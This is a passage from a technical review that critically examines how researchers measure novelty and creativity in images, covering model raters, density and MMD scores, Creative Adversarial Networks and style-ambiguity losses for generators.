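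The third was OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025 that can read both text and images. Chhetri and colleagues had asked the participants how they had decided on their ratings, and turned the answers into three instructions for the model. It should give higher marks to unfamiliar subjects, to pictures without a plain background, and to pictures that weren't photographs. They converted its marks to the participants' range of 1 to 5 and calculated two kinds of accuracy:

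absolute accuracy = share of images with exactly the same mark

relative accuracy = average of 1 − |model − people| / (largest error possible for that image)

If people rate an image 2, a model's worst possible answer is 5, which is off by 3. An answer of 3 is off by 1 and scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. By these measures, o3 scored 49% and 77%.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the measure is lenient. A program that answers 3 for every image never scores below 50%, and it averages 67% if people's marks are spread evenly from 1 to 5. In the same study, o3 estimated how emotionally stirring each image in another set was. It matched people's marks only 4% of the time, yet its relative accuracy was 72%. A rank correlation would have been easier to interpret.

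Results were stronger in a second run, in which 20 new participants rated the same 45 images for novelty. o3 reached 67% absolute and 90% relative accuracy, far more than a constant answer could achieve, so the model did learn something useful from the instructions. However, the instructions came from people who had rated the same images, which gave o3 an advantage that no distance score has. The test was fair because the raters were new, but it would be harder with new images.

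The third instruction is unlikely to work for generated images. The set mixed photographs with drawings and computer graphics, so "not a photograph" helped to separate them. If every image is generated, the rule either gives them all the same high mark or gives low marks to those that look most like photographs. It would also score yet another cartoon dragon above a photograph of something nobody has seen before. Dragons are a cliché in fantasy art, but the participants were comparing pictures with everyday life, where dragons are rare.

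Chhetri and colleagues then predicted creativity ratings from novelty, surprise and emotional effect. Predictions based partly on people's marks had a relative accuracy of 79% to 81%, and those based only on o3's marks had 77% to 78%. They call the two statistically identical because the differences weren't significant, but they report no equivalence test. In a separate comparison, people's novelty ratings predicted creativity better than o3's did.

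### Drawings by people and by Stable Diffusion

Without such instructions, a model can judge images quite differently from people. Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, collected 1,000 drawings that started from abstract shapes. Twenty-seven visual artists and 26 other people made some of the drawings, and the image generator Stable Diffusion made the rest, given either the shape and a basic prompt or the same prompt with a person's idea added. Using the same scoring instructions, 255 people and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rated the drawings from 1 to 7 for originality and four other qualities.

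People rated the artists' drawings as the most original, followed by the non-artists' drawings, then those Stable Diffusion made from a borrowed idea, and finally those it made on its own. GPT-4o gave its highest originality marks to the drawings Stable Diffusion made from a borrowed idea. It also rated Stable Diffusion's unaided drawings lowest, but it separated the other groups much less clearly than people did and tended to give higher marks overall. These comparisons use group averages, so we don't know how well GPT-4o could pick the more original of two drawings by artists.

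Stable Diffusion's prompts asked for a *children's* drawing, which could explain some of its low ratings from people, but not why GPT-4o ranked the same drawings differently.

The human ratings are also a doubtful measure of novelty. Raters scored each drawing for liking, vividness, originality, aesthetics and curiosity, always in that order, and a single factor explained 82% of the variation in the five ratings. Raters who liked a drawing also tended to call it original, so even a distance score that captured novelty perfectly would differ from their originality ratings for novel but ugly drawings.

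## Novelty of image collections: art contests and a copyright test

The rarity score depends on a few neighbouring images. Researchers in two 2026 studies modelled whole collections instead. One group estimated how probable each picture in an online art contest was, given the pictures from other contests. The other tested whether two sets of pictures could have come from the same source.

### Remix parties

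Artbreeder is a website where people use image generators to combine existing pictures and add text prompts. Since April 2024, it has held daily contests called remix parties. The site posts a seed image, and users remix it or any other image in the party, keeping part of the original and adding something new. Other users can like an entry.

For *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026) collected 130,882 images from 368 of these parties. They embedded the images and prompts with OpenCLIP, an open version of the CLIP encoder. They then trained a density model on the odd-numbered parties and used it to score the even-numbered ones:

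novelty = 1 / estimated probability

They split the parties because a model tends to give a high probability to pictures it has already learned from, however odd they are.

A density model estimates how crowded each region of the embedding space is. The simplest one, a histogram, divides the range of values into bins and counts the pictures in each. This is practical when each picture has only one number, but OpenCLIP produces 1,024 numbers per picture. Even two bins for each number would give more than 10^308 combinations, nearly all of them empty.

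A masked autoregressive flow, the kind of model used here, avoids this problem by taking the entries in order. It learns a bell curve for the first entry, then one for each later entry, with a centre and width that depend on the entries before it. Multiplying the heights of these curves at the entries' values gives the density. Stacking several such passes lets the model learn more complicated shapes.

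Suppose an embedding has two entries, one that is high for steampunk scenes and one that is high for brass colours. (Real entries rarely have such clear meanings.) The first entry has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The second is usually close to the first, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Picture | Embedding | Density | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steampunk scene in brass | (1, 1) | 0.242 × 0.798 = 0.193 | 5.2 |
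| Steampunk scene in pastels | (1, −1) | 0.242 × 0.00027 = 0.000065 | about 15,400 |

Neither steampunk nor pastel is unusual here, but the combination is. Because these scores can differ so much, Youngblood and colleagues analysed their logarithms.

### More likes, fewer remixes

An increase of one standard deviation in novelty was associated with about 4% more likes and 1% fewer remixes, after adjusting for the time of entry, the number of participants and other factors. Youngblood and colleagues conclude that people enjoy novel pictures but prefer to build on familiar ones. The 1% difference is weak support for that conclusion, and their model explains only 9% of the variation in remixing, which they give as a reason for caution. An increase of one standard deviation in a picture's complexity, measured by how many segments a program divides it into, was associated with a larger drop in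 remixes, of 7%.

The study also measured each picture's cosine distance from its parents, the pictures it was made from, and this gave the opposite pattern. Pictures further from their parents got about 1% fewer likes and 4% more remixes. When choosing what to remix, people slightly avoided pictures that were unusual for Artbreeder but favoured those further from their parents, so whether they avoid novelty depends on the reference set.

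The model behind the density score learned only from other parties, so a close copy of a strange seed image would score as novel. This may partly explain why novel parents tended to have novel children. The training parties also covered the whole 13 months, so the first picture in a style that later became popular would score as ordinary.

Youngblood and colleagues warn that a picture in a sparse region is unusual but "not necessarily aesthetically or semantically valuable". It may be inventive or just incoherent. The extra likes suggest that the novel pictures weren't mostly failures, but nobody rated them for novelty, so we don't know whether viewers would agree with the scores.

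### Comparing two collections

Patent, copyright and trademark law all require judging whether a work differs enough from existing ones. Courts usually compare one work with another. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that this doesn't suit an image generator, which can produce any number of pictures. They propose comparing a sample of its output with a sample of human work, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

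The first step is to embed all the works. A formula called a kernel then converts the distance between any two embeddings into a similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart:

similarity = exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

Here σ controls how quickly similarity falls. Mukherjee and Chang set it to the median distance between all the works in the two samples. The last step combines three averages:

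MMD² = average similarity among human works + average similarity among AI works − 2 × average similarity between human and AI works

If both samples come from the same source, the three averages should be about equal and the result should be close to 0.

In an invented example with three human paintings and three AI images, any two human paintings have a similarity of 0.8, any two AI images 0.9, and any mixed pair 0.4. MMD² is then 0.8 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.9.

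To test whether chance could produce such a value, we shuffle the six pictures and divide them into two groups of three. Swapping one human painting with one AI image lowers the averages within the groups to 0.53 and 0.57, raises the average between them to 0.60, and lowers MMD² to −0.10. Of the 20 possible ways to divide the pictures, 18 give this result. Only the original grouping and the same grouping with the labels swapped give 0.9, so p = 2/20 = 0.10. Although the original groups are perfectly separated, six pictures are too few to rule out chance.

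Larger samples have too many possible deals to list, so Mukherjee and Chang used 500 random shuffles:

p = (1 + number of shuffles with an MMD² at least as large as the real one) / 501

They called a difference significant if p was below 0.01. They report that six or seven pictures from each source were enough to distinguish human art from Stable Diffusion's images reliably in every style. That is close to the minimum of five that the test needs to reach significance. Even a perfect separation gives p = 2/70, or 0.03, with four pictures from each source, and 2/252, or 0.008, with five.

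### Ten styles and three encoders

The pictures came from AI-ArtBench, a dataset that Rammuni Silva, Lotfi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ArtBrain*. It contains human art in ten styles, along with images in the same styles from two early generators, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion. Mukherjee and Chang drew 250 pictures per style from each source and compared them in three representations:

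- CLIP, in the version they used, learned from web pictures that, according to the paper, date from before generative AI was in wide use.
- DreamSim learned partly from generated images, and its developers tuned it to match people's judgements of which pictures look alike.
- Stable Diffusion's latent space is the compressed form in which the generator builds a picture before converting it to pixels.

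The table shows MMD² averaged over the ten styles.

| Comparison | CLIP | DreamSim | Latent space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human art and Stable Diffusion | 0.235 | 0.145 | 0.047 |
| Human art and Latent Diffusion | 0.163 | 0.107 | 0.018 |

The difference was significant for both generators in every style and every representation. In a check with CLIP, two samples from the same source never differed significantly.

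Mukherjee and Chang call this a perceptual paradox, because the 50 people whom Rammuni Silva and colleagues tested identified AI images with only about 58% accuracy. But those people judged pictures one at a time, and weak signals add up across a collection, as they did in the group tests by Cintas and colleagues. Someone with 58% accuracy would get about 145 out of 250 pictures right, and the chance of doing that well by guessing is less than 1%.

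The size of the gap is harder to interpret than its significance. Elsewhere in the paper, the CLIP gap between human art and Stable Diffusion is 0.837 instead of 0.235, apparently because the researchers first compressed the embeddings to 64 entries with the program UMAP. On that scale, Impressionism and Realism are 0.027 apart, and Art Nouveau and Japanese ukiyo-e prints are 0.859 apart. The researchers conclude that AI art differs from human art about as much as the most dissimilar human styles do from each other.

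However, values near 0.8 may mean only that two groups don't overlap. If two tight clusters of 250 pictures are a distance D apart, slightly more than half of all pairs have one picture in each cluster, so the median distance, and therefore σ, is D. Similarity is then about 1 within a cluster and exp(−1/2), or 0.61, between clusters, which makes MMD² about 0.79 for any D. UMAP also tends to pull clusters apart, so two pairs of collections could both score about 0.8 even if one pair was much further apart in the original embeddings.

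### Outliers or traces of the generator?

The gap is largest in CLIP, which was trained mostly on human-made images, so Mukherjee and Chang infer that AI images are "genuine outliers in the semantic space of human creativity". On this reading, generators produce images in regions of that space where human artists have made very few. The gap is small in the latent space because developers train a generator to match existing pictures there.

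The latent space keeps much of a picture's layout, so two portraits with the heads in different places can be far apart. If such differences are large within each collection, they may also make the gap between the collections look small by comparison.

The main rival explanation is that CLIP picks up traces of the generator that have little to do with what a picture shows. Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, plotted embeddings of human and AI paintings along the two directions in which they varied most. The two kinds largely separated, although nobody had trained the encoder to distinguish them. Asperti then moved AI images along the first of these directions by making pixel changes that people could hardly see. In one case, an image moved from 0.03 to 0.43, though no pixel value changed by more than 4.4% of its range.

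This shows that the direction separating the two kinds of painting is sensitive to details people barely notice. It doesn't prove that such details cause the separation, because researchers can often change a network's output greatly with tiny, carefully chosen changes to its input. The separation also remained after cropping, heavy shrinking and conversion to greyscale, which would remove many simple pixel-level traces. Asperti found that patterns spread over several scales of the image explained part of the separation, but much is still unexplained.

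Generators do leave traces in their images. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) groups 27 generators by the features of their images and places HiDream with the Flux family, whose autoencoder HiDream reuses. But those features came from a network trained to identify generators, so the result doesn't show that CLIP embeddings capture the same traces.

Subject matter probably contributes too. *NS-Net* (2025) compares 1,000 real photographs with 1,000 generated images. CLIP separated them well when their subjects were unrelated, but much less clearly when the generated images were made from descriptions of the photographs. Mukherjee and Chang have some evidence that subject matter isn't the full explanation. When they compared 200 of Monet's water lily paintings with 200 Stable Diffusion images of water lilies in his style, MMD² was 0.375, higher than the average for the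 ten styles.

That comparison is also flawed, because all the AI images came from one prompt and were probably much alike, and MMD rises when one collection is less diverse. In the example with six pictures, making the AI images identical to each other would raise both their average similarity and MMD² from 0.9 to 1. A generator that produced the same picture every time would therefore score as more distinctive.

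Image size may also matter. In AI-ArtBench, the human pictures are 256 pixels wide and Stable Diffusion's are 768. Latent Diffusion's images differ from the human ones despite being the same size, so size can't explain everything. But it could help explain why Stable Diffusion's images differ more.

Mukherjee and Chang checked whether added noise and watermarks affected the result, and mild versions made no significant difference. But they compared each altered painting with a set that contained its original. These near-duplicates push MMD² below 0 and make a small shift hard to detect, which would explain why many of the p-values were 1.00.

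A better control would be to encode and decode human paintings with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which leaves the subject and composition nearly unchanged but may add traces of the generator. If this moved the paintings most of the way towards the AI images in CLIP's embedding space, we could infer little about human visual culture from the gap. Until someone runs this control, the CLIP result is good evidence that the collections differ but weak evidence that the AI images contain new ideas.

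The gap has grown with newer generators, from 0.16 for Latent Diffusion in 2021 to 0.30 for FLUX-Krea in 2025. This need not mean that the newer generators are more inventive. Mukherjee and Chang note that later models tend towards photorealism, and pictures that look like photographs will differ from a collection of paintings.

### Finding the new groups

MMD gives the size of a difference but doesn't identify the pictures responsible for it. The kernel-based entropic novelty (KEN) score, which Zhang, Li and Farnia (2024) proposed in *An Interpretable Evaluation of Entropy-based Novelty of Generative Models*, finds kinds of images that are more common in one collection than in another. (A discriminator can make a related comparison for a single image by estimating the ratio of the two collections' densities.)

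KEN uses the similarities between pictures to find groups and estimate each group's share of its collection. It then subtracts the group's share of the reference collection and keeps only the positive remainders. If λ is the remainder for one group and S is the sum of all the remainders, then

KEN = sum of λ × log(S/λ) over the groups

Suppose the reference collection contains only dogs, and a generator produces 40% dogs, 30% seals and 30% whales. The remainders are 0.3 each for seals and whales, so S = 0.6 and KEN = 0.6 × log 2, or 0.42. If the generator instead produces 40% dogs and 60% seals, KEN is 0.6 × log 1 = 0, although most of its pictures show an animal absent from the reference collection. With real pictures the score would be above 0, because seals vary and would form smaller groups, but the formula still gives a higher score to several new kinds than to one.

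The groups may be more useful than the score. When the researchers compared face generators, they found that one produced more people in sunglasses than another. A court could understand that difference more easily than an MMD² of 0.235. But KEN also depends on the encoder, and a group may count as new only because the encoder responds to something that viewers don't notice.

### One disputed image

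A generator that merely reproduces its training data can still produce output that is statistically distinguishable from human art, contrary to what Mukherjee and Chang argue. The two would be indistinguishable only if the generator copied every kind of picture as often as it occurs in the training data. Suppose a generator repeatedly copies a single human painting. Its outputs have a similarity of 1 to each other and, as in the earlier example, 0.8 to the other human paintings. MMD² is then about 0.8 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.2, so with enough pictures the test would classify the generator as distinctive.

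Occasional copying barely affects the result. If a generator draws a share ε of its output from the human collection and the rest is new, then

MMD² = (1 − ε)² × MMD² for the new pictures alone

If the new pictures have an MMD² of 0.235, copying 1% of the time lowers the result only to 0.230. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that their test can miss such cases and recommend a separate search for copies.

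The copyright test compared 2,500 images from each generator with 2,500 human works. It flagged any image closer to a human work than 99% of human works are to their nearest neighbour in the same style. By chance, each similarity measure should have flagged about 25 images per generator. CLIP similarity flagged none. Two other measures together flagged seven, all from Latent Diffusion, and none of the seven had the same subject as the human work it matched.

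The search found no matches, but it could have missed copies. If CLIP separates AI images from human ones for any reason, including traces of the generator, an AI image will look less similar to every human work, and a threshold based on human pairs will be too lenient. The 2,500 works are also a tiny part of the generators' training data, so the search would miss a copy of almost any other painting.

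Neither a significant MMD nor one near 0 can therefore show whether a disputed image was copied. A court would still have to compare the image with the work it supposedly copies. The test is more useful for claims about a generator's output as a whole, provided that the sample is fair. Either side in a lawsuit could choose prompts that make the output look more or less like the human collection, so Mukherjee and Chang want courts to enforce strict rules for sampling.

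## Creative Adversarial Networks: rewarding images that fit no known style

An image generator can also be trained on a novelty score, so that it learns to make pictures that score well. The best-known example is the Creative Adversarial Network, which Elgammal, Liu and colleagues (2017) introduced in *CAN*. Its generator gets a reward for pictures that look like paintings but fit no established style.

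### The contest and the second signal

CAN is a modified GAN. In an ordinary GAN, the generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a picture comes from the training set. Write D(x) for the probability it gives a real picture x, and D(G(z)) for the probability it gives a picture that the generator made from the random numbers z. Both networks train on the same quantity:

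V = average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

The discriminator is trained to raise V and the generator to lower it. If the discriminator scores real pictures 0.9 and generated ones 0.2, V is ln 0.9 + ln 0.8, or −0.33. If the generator improves until every picture scores 0.5, V falls to −1.39. The generator receives no real pictures and learns only from the discriminator's scores.

Elgammal and colleagues object that this contest does not reward the generator for originality. If the generator could copy paintings from the training set, it would immediately fool the discriminator.

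Their discriminator therefore has two outputs. It learned from 75,753 paintings on WikiArt, an online collection, each labelled with one of 25 styles from Early Renaissance to Pop Art. The first output is the usual probability that a picture is real. Elgammal and colleagues read it as "art or not art", although it only reflects resemblance to the training paintings. The second output is a probability for each style. The generator is rewarded when the first output is high and the second is spread evenly over the styles.

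The generator has to balance these two goals because they conflict. Most of the training paintings have a recognizable style, so a picture that resembled them perfectly would usually be easy to classify.

### The style ambiguity loss

A loss is a penalty that a network learns to reduce. CAN's penalty for a recognizable style is

loss = −Σ [(1/K) log D_c(c_k|x) + (1 − 1/K) log(1 − D_c(c_k|x))]

where the sum runs over the K styles, here 25, and D_c(c_k|x) is the probability that picture x belongs to style k. The formula treats the classification as 25 yes-or-no questions, such as "is this Baroque?", and the penalty is lowest when the answer to each is 1/25, or 4%.

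If the classifier gives each of the 25 styles the same probability, 4%, each style contributes 0.04 × ln 0.04 + 0.96 × ln 0.96 = −0.168, so the loss is 25 × 0.168 = 4.20, the minimum. If it instead gives Impressionism 97.6% and every other style 0.1%, the Impressionism term is 0.04 × ln 0.976 + 0.96 × ln 0.024 = −3.58 and the other 24 terms are −0.277 each, so the loss is 10.24.

Entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each style, would be a simpler choice. It also reaches its optimum when all styles are equally probable, but it behaves differently when the classifier is nearly certain.

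| Classifier's verdict | CAN's loss (lower is better) | Entropy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 styles at 4% | 4.20 | 3.22 |
| Two styles at 48.85%, the rest at 0.1% | 7.72 | 0.86 |
| One style at 97.6%, the rest at 0.1% | 10.24 | 0.19 |
| One style at 99.976%, the rest at 0.001% | 19.05 | 0.003 |

Between the last two rows, entropy hardly changes, while CAN's loss nearly doubles. Training on entropy would therefore do little to move a generator away from a picture that is obviously Impressionist. CAN's loss has a much stronger effect because the penalty keeps growing as the classifier gets more certain.

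### New, but not too new

CAN draws on the ideas of two psychologists. Daniel Berlyne held that art changes how alert or excited viewers are, mainly through its novelty, surprise, complexity, ambiguity and puzzlingness. People prefer a moderate amount of this stimulation, because too little bores them and too much repels them. A graph of liking against stimulation is therefore an upside-down U, called the Wundt curve.

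Colin Martindale used the same idea to explain the history of art. Viewers get used to what they have seen, so artists have to keep making their work more stimulating. They do this in small steps to avoid putting viewers off, and they break with a style when it has little left to offer. Elgammal and colleagues conclude that a creative generator should stay close to existing art while departing from its styles.

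The evidence for the Wundt curve in generated art is weak. Jha, Chang and Elhoseiny (2021), in *Wölfflin's Affective Generative Analysis for Visual Art*, compared two generators, StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, with and without CAN's loss. From each of the four versions, they picked the 100 pictures closest to a training painting and the 100 furthest from one. People liked the closest pictures more in all four cases, and the largest gap was 3.61 against 3.01 out of 5. That fits the falling side of the curve, but the comparison doesn't show the rising side, where pictures are dull because they are too familiar. The distant pictures may also include more botched ones, which people would dislike however novel they were.

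Martindale's part of the argument concerns an audience tired of existing art, but most of the people who rated CAN's pictures were online workers, many of whom may still enjoy Impressionism. If artists keep raising the level of stimulation, recent work should also seem newer than older work. In CAN's experiments, paintings from the 2016 Art Basel fair were rated less novel than Abstract Expressionist paintings, but this comparison is a poor test of Martindale's argument. Elgammal and colleagues had removed works with clear figures or obvious brush strokes, which may have left the plainer ones, and six of the 25 fair paintings date from before 1990.

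The last step, from breaking with a style to confusing a style classifier, is the most doubtful. Berlyne used "ambiguity" to mean a conflict in the information a viewer gets from a picture. CAN measures how uncertain a classifier is about which of 25 style labels applies, and a viewer who has never heard of Fauvism won't notice that a picture is hard to place between Fauvism and Expressionism. Artists who break with a style also tend to start a new one. Cubist paintings differ from earlier art but also resemble each other, and CAN's loss rewards only the difference.

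### A new style, a blend or a blur

When the classifier is undecided, the image may be in a new style, but it may also be a blend of old styles or unrecognizable to the classifier. The loss doesn't identify which of these is the case, but it does favor some over others. As the table shows, an even blend of two styles gets a loss of 7.72, far above the minimum.

An unreadable picture, such as a grey blur, could score much better on style ambiguity than a convincing fusion of Cubism and Baroque. If a picture gave the classifier no information about style, the classifier's best prediction would be each style's share of the training set: 17% for Impressionism, 14% for Realism and only 0.1% for action painting. The style-ambiguity loss for that prediction is 4.88, close to the minimum of 4.20. The "art or not art" signal therefore has to penalize such pictures.

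The list of styles causes a smaller problem. It has separate entries for Cubism, Analytical Cubism and Synthetic Cubism, so a picture is perfectly "ambiguous" only if the classifier gives those three a combined probability of 12%. When the classifier splits its probability among the three, the picture may be an ordinary Cubist painting.

The classifier might confidently label an image in a truly new style as one of the styles it was trained on. Its style probabilities add up to 1, so it has no "none of these" option. Classifiers of this kind compute the probabilities from their raw outputs in a final step called softmax. According to *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021), softmax probabilities can show uncertainty where two classes overlap, but the classifier's confidence doesn't fall far from the training data.

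In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) used handwritten digits to demonstrate the problem. They trained classifiers on clear digits and on deliberately ambiguous ones, then tested them on pictures of clothes, which the classifiers had never seen. Entropy was high for the ambiguous digits, as it should be. For clothes, it could be anywhere from low to high, and classifiers trained on the same data could give different results for the same picture.

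Entropy can be more reliable than this. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained a classifier on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, the entropy of its predictions separated those pictures from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.94. But the CIFAR-10 classes hardly overlap, so high entropy usually indicated an unfamiliar image. Painting styles often overlap, so the digit experiment is the closer comparison.

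Training a generator against the style classifier also risks teaching it to exploit the classifier's weaknesses. The classifier learns its labels only from real paintings, so its training doesn't correct these weaknesses when a generated picture exploits them. Asperti's tiny pixel changes could move an image far in CLIP's embedding space. A generator might similarly learn a texture that confuses the classifier while people still see an ordinary landscape.

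CAN's pictures were mostly abstract, with no recognizable figures. Elgammal and colleagues asked whether this was originality or a failure to imitate art, so they trained a version whose discriminator still learned the styles but whose generator had no ambiguity loss. It produced ghostly portraits, landscapes and buildings, which rules out the possibility that CAN's design was incapable of imitation. But removing every recognizable subject is also an easy way to confuse a style classifier, and the abstract pictures fit that explanation as well as they fit originality.

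### What viewers said

The main rating experiment used 125 pictures by CAN, 76 by a plain GAN, and 25 paintings from each of the two human collections. Ten people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated each picture from 1 to 5 on five qualities, then guessed whether an artist or a computer had made it.

| Pictures | Liking | Novelty | Surprise | Ambiguity | Complexity | Judged to be by an artist |
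|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.13 | 3.54 | 3.34 | 75% |
| Plain GAN | 3.23 | 3.08 | 3.21 | 3.37 | 3.18 | 65% |
| Abstract Expressionists | 3.38 | 3.03 | 2.95 | 3.17 | 2.90 | 85% |
| Art Basel 2016 | 2.95 | 2.69 | 2.36 | 2.79 | 2.46 | 48% |

CAN's images had the highest average novelty rating, but Elgammal and colleagues note that ratings for the five qualities differed little between the sets. They report a significance test only for the last column. Their standard deviations for novelty, 0.44 for CAN and 0.50 for the GAN, appear to describe variation between pictures. If so, and if the ratings are roughly normal, a random CAN picture would get a higher novelty rating than a random GAN picture about 61% of the time. The gap between the averages is small, though probably not due to chance.

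The four sets also rank in the same order on novelty, ambiguity and complexity. People may have given busy pictures high marks on all three questions, much as one general impression dominated the ratings of the Stable Diffusion drawings. CAN's pictures were rated slightly less surprising than the plain GAN's, even though CAN was meant to raise all of Berlyne's qualities.

The guesses about authorship depended on when people made them. In an earlier experiment with 18 participants, people guessed before answering most other questions, and 53% of the guesses for CAN's pictures were "artist". When the question came last, the figure was 75% for the same pictures. Neither figure is much evidence of novelty, because a perfect copy of a Rembrandt would also pass as an artist's work.

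The most relevant experiment compared CAN with the version that had no ambiguity loss. Art history students saw one picture from each, side by side, and chose CAN's as more novel 59.47% of the time and as more appealing 60% of the time. The paper doesn't give the number of students or choices, but a figure of 59.47% requires at least 190 choices. Guessing would be unlikely to produce 113 out of 190 if the choices were independent, but they probably weren't, since each student made several. The students were also comparing CAN's mostly abstract pictures with half-formed portraits and landscapes, so many may have found abstraction itself more novel.

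All these experiments compare groups of pictures. Elgammal and colleagues never checked whether people found the pictures with the most even style probabilities the most novel. Their results suggest that adding the ambiguity loss to training may make a generator's output seem a little newer, but they don't show that style ambiguity can score the novelty of a single picture.

### From paintings to clothes

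Sbai, Elhoseiny and colleagues (2018), in *Design Inspiration from Generative Networks*, applied CAN's loss to clothing, where originality is limited because the result must be wearable. They trained generators on 4,157 pictures of garments covering seven shapes and seven textures. They also tried a simpler loss, −Σ (1/K) log p, which drops the yes-or-no questions and compares all the probabilities at once with an even spread.

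They then selected 800 pictures from each generator, and five people rated each picture. The table gives the average ratings for novelty of shape, on a scale of 1 to 5, when the ambiguity loss applied to shape. DCGAN is the generator design that CAN uses, and StackGAN is a design that first makes a small picture and then a larger one.

| Training | DCGAN | StackGAN |
|---|---|---|
| No ambiguity loss | 3.32 | 3.45 |
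| CAN's loss | 3.28 | 3.56 |
| The simpler loss | 3.58 | 3.27 |

The DCGAN in the first row did learn to classify shapes and textures, so the comparison matches the one the art history students made. Here, CAN's loss made no useful difference. The simpler loss raised the novelty rating with one design and lowered it with the other. Sbai and colleagues correctly emphasize that their own loss produced the best-rated generator, but the table suggests that the effect of an ambiguity loss depends heavily on the network it is used with.

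This study also correlated automatic scores with people's ratings, using randomly chosen pictures from all the generators. Scores based on the shape and texture classifiers' uncertainty correlated with rated shape novelty at 0.51 and rated texture novelty at 0.48. These results would provide the missing support for style ambiguity if a higher score meant more uncertainty, but the paper is inconsistent on this point. The published formula is entropy, which is high when the classifier is undecided, but the text describes the score as high when the shape or texture is easy to identify. If the text is correct, people tended to rate more conventional garments as more novel.

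Even if the formula is right, average brightness predicted shape novelty better, with a correlation of 0.65. The number of dark pixels also correlated positively, at 0.54, which is odd because bright pictures should have fewer of them. Sbai and colleagues found that people had trouble judging novelty from generated pictures alone. When they drew their own Wundt curve, they measured novelty by distance from the training set instead.

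Jha and colleagues' study of paintings tested single pictures more clearly, but it measured liking rather than novelty. For each of their four generators, they picked the 100 pictures that most confused a separately trained style classifier. In every case, people liked these slightly less than 100 random pictures from the same generator, by 0.06 to 0.30 points. Yet adding CAN's loss raised average liking for both designs, from 3.12 to 3.20 and from 3.02 to 3.23. The loss may have improved the pictures for some other reason, or moderate ambiguity may help while the most extreme ambiguity does harm. Novelty ratings for the same pictures could have separated style ambiguity from the effects of quality. The closest to such a test is the digit study by Das and colleagues, in which entropy was higher for novel images than for ordinary ones but highest for inconclusive ones.

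### Style ambiguity after GANs

Hereu and Hu (2024) extended CAN to portraits, and *Unrolled Creative Adversarial Network For Generating Novel Musical Pieces* (2025) applied its loss to music. In *Creative Walk Adversarial Networks*, Jha, Yi and colleagues (2022) changed the signal to take account of how the generated pictures in a batch relate to each other, whereas CAN scores each picture separately. Their program starts at the centre of each known style and takes a random walk through the batch, moving between similar pictures. It rewards the generator if the walks end at points that it can't assign to any one style. People liked the results more than those of StyleGAN2 with CAN's loss, but the researchers asked them only how much they liked each picture and whether an artist had made it, not how novel it was.

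By 2024, diffusion models, which make a picture by gradually removing noise, had largely replaced GANs. Baker (2024), in *Using Multimodal Foundation Models and Clustering for Improved Style Ambiguity Loss*, trained Stable Diffusion 2 further with style ambiguity as the reward and evaluated the pictures only with automatic scores. A later version, *Style Ambiguity Loss Without Labeled Datasets* (Baker, 2024), added a second reward for matching the prompt and a test with people:

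reward = −λ₁ × (cross-entropy between the style probabilities and an even spread) + λ₂ × (CLIP similarity between picture and prompt)

The two λs set the weight of each part. CLIP similarity replaces CAN's "art or not art" signal, but it measures how well the image matches the prompt rather than whether it resembles a painting.

Baker compared three style classifiers. One was a discriminator trained as in CAN. Another used CLIP to compare a picture with the names of the styles. The third needed no labels. It sorted paintings into clusters by their CLIP embeddings and turned 1/distance to each cluster's centre into probabilities with softmax. People answered CAN's questions about five pictures from each model, with these average novelty ratings:

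| Style classifier | Based on all of WikiArt (27 styles) | Based on ten styles |
|---|---|---|
| CAN-style discriminator | 2.78 | 2.73 |
| CLIP and style names | 2.92 | 3.03 |
| Clusters of paintings | 2.76 | 3.33 |

The clusters gave both the best result and nearly the worst, depending on the paintings. Baker doesn't give the number of raters, but all the averages are multiples of 1/125, which fits 25 people rating five pictures. The main problem is that five pictures are too few, which more raters wouldn't fix. If ratings vary from picture to picture as much as they did in CAN's experiment, an average over five is uncertain by about 0.2, so a gap of 0.3 between two models could easily come from the choice of pictures.

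The cluster method also measures something different from CAN's original score, because a picture becomes more "ambiguous" simply by being farther from every cluster centre. If a picture is at a distance of 0.5 from one centre and 1 from another, the reciprocals are 2 and 1, and softmax turns them into probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the picture is ten times as far from both, the reciprocals are 0.2 and 0.1, and the probabilities are 52% and 48%. This is useful for a novelty score because a picture unlike any known style now counts as ambiguous, but a meaningless picture does too.

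Baker's descriptions of the pictures suggest that this danger is real. Both models trained with a CAN-style discriminator, and the one using CLIP with all 27 style names, produced blurry abstract patterns that didn't match their prompts. The cluster model based on all of WikiArt kept producing men's faces whatever the prompt. A reward for style ambiguity doesn't prevent such repetition because it scores each picture on its own. Zammit, Liapis and Yannakakis (2022) criticize GANs on the same grounds in *Seeding Diversity into AI Art*, arguing that a network that makes each picture in isolation has no information about how it differs from earlier ones.

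The human test left out the original Stable Diffusion 2, so we can compare the three classifiers with each other, but we can't tell whether training for style ambiguity made the pictures more novel.

Tests of other methods for making diffusion models creative have improved in some ways. *Enhancing Creative Generation on Stable Diffusion-based Models* (2025) describes a method that amplifies some of a model's internal features when the prompt contains the word "creative". Its user study included the unmodified models and asked separately about novelty and usability, meaning whether the picture still showed the requested object. Novelty rose and usability fell by less, a trade-off that a single question about creativity would not have shown. *Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models* (2026) used such a question, asking people which of two methods had produced the more creative set of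 three pictures. The new method won 70.8% of the votes for aliens and 75% for vehicles, which would fit 17 and 18 votes out of 24. Like CAN's experiments, both studies compare only groups of pictures.

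## Scoring finished works with a discriminator: the DeepCreativity measure

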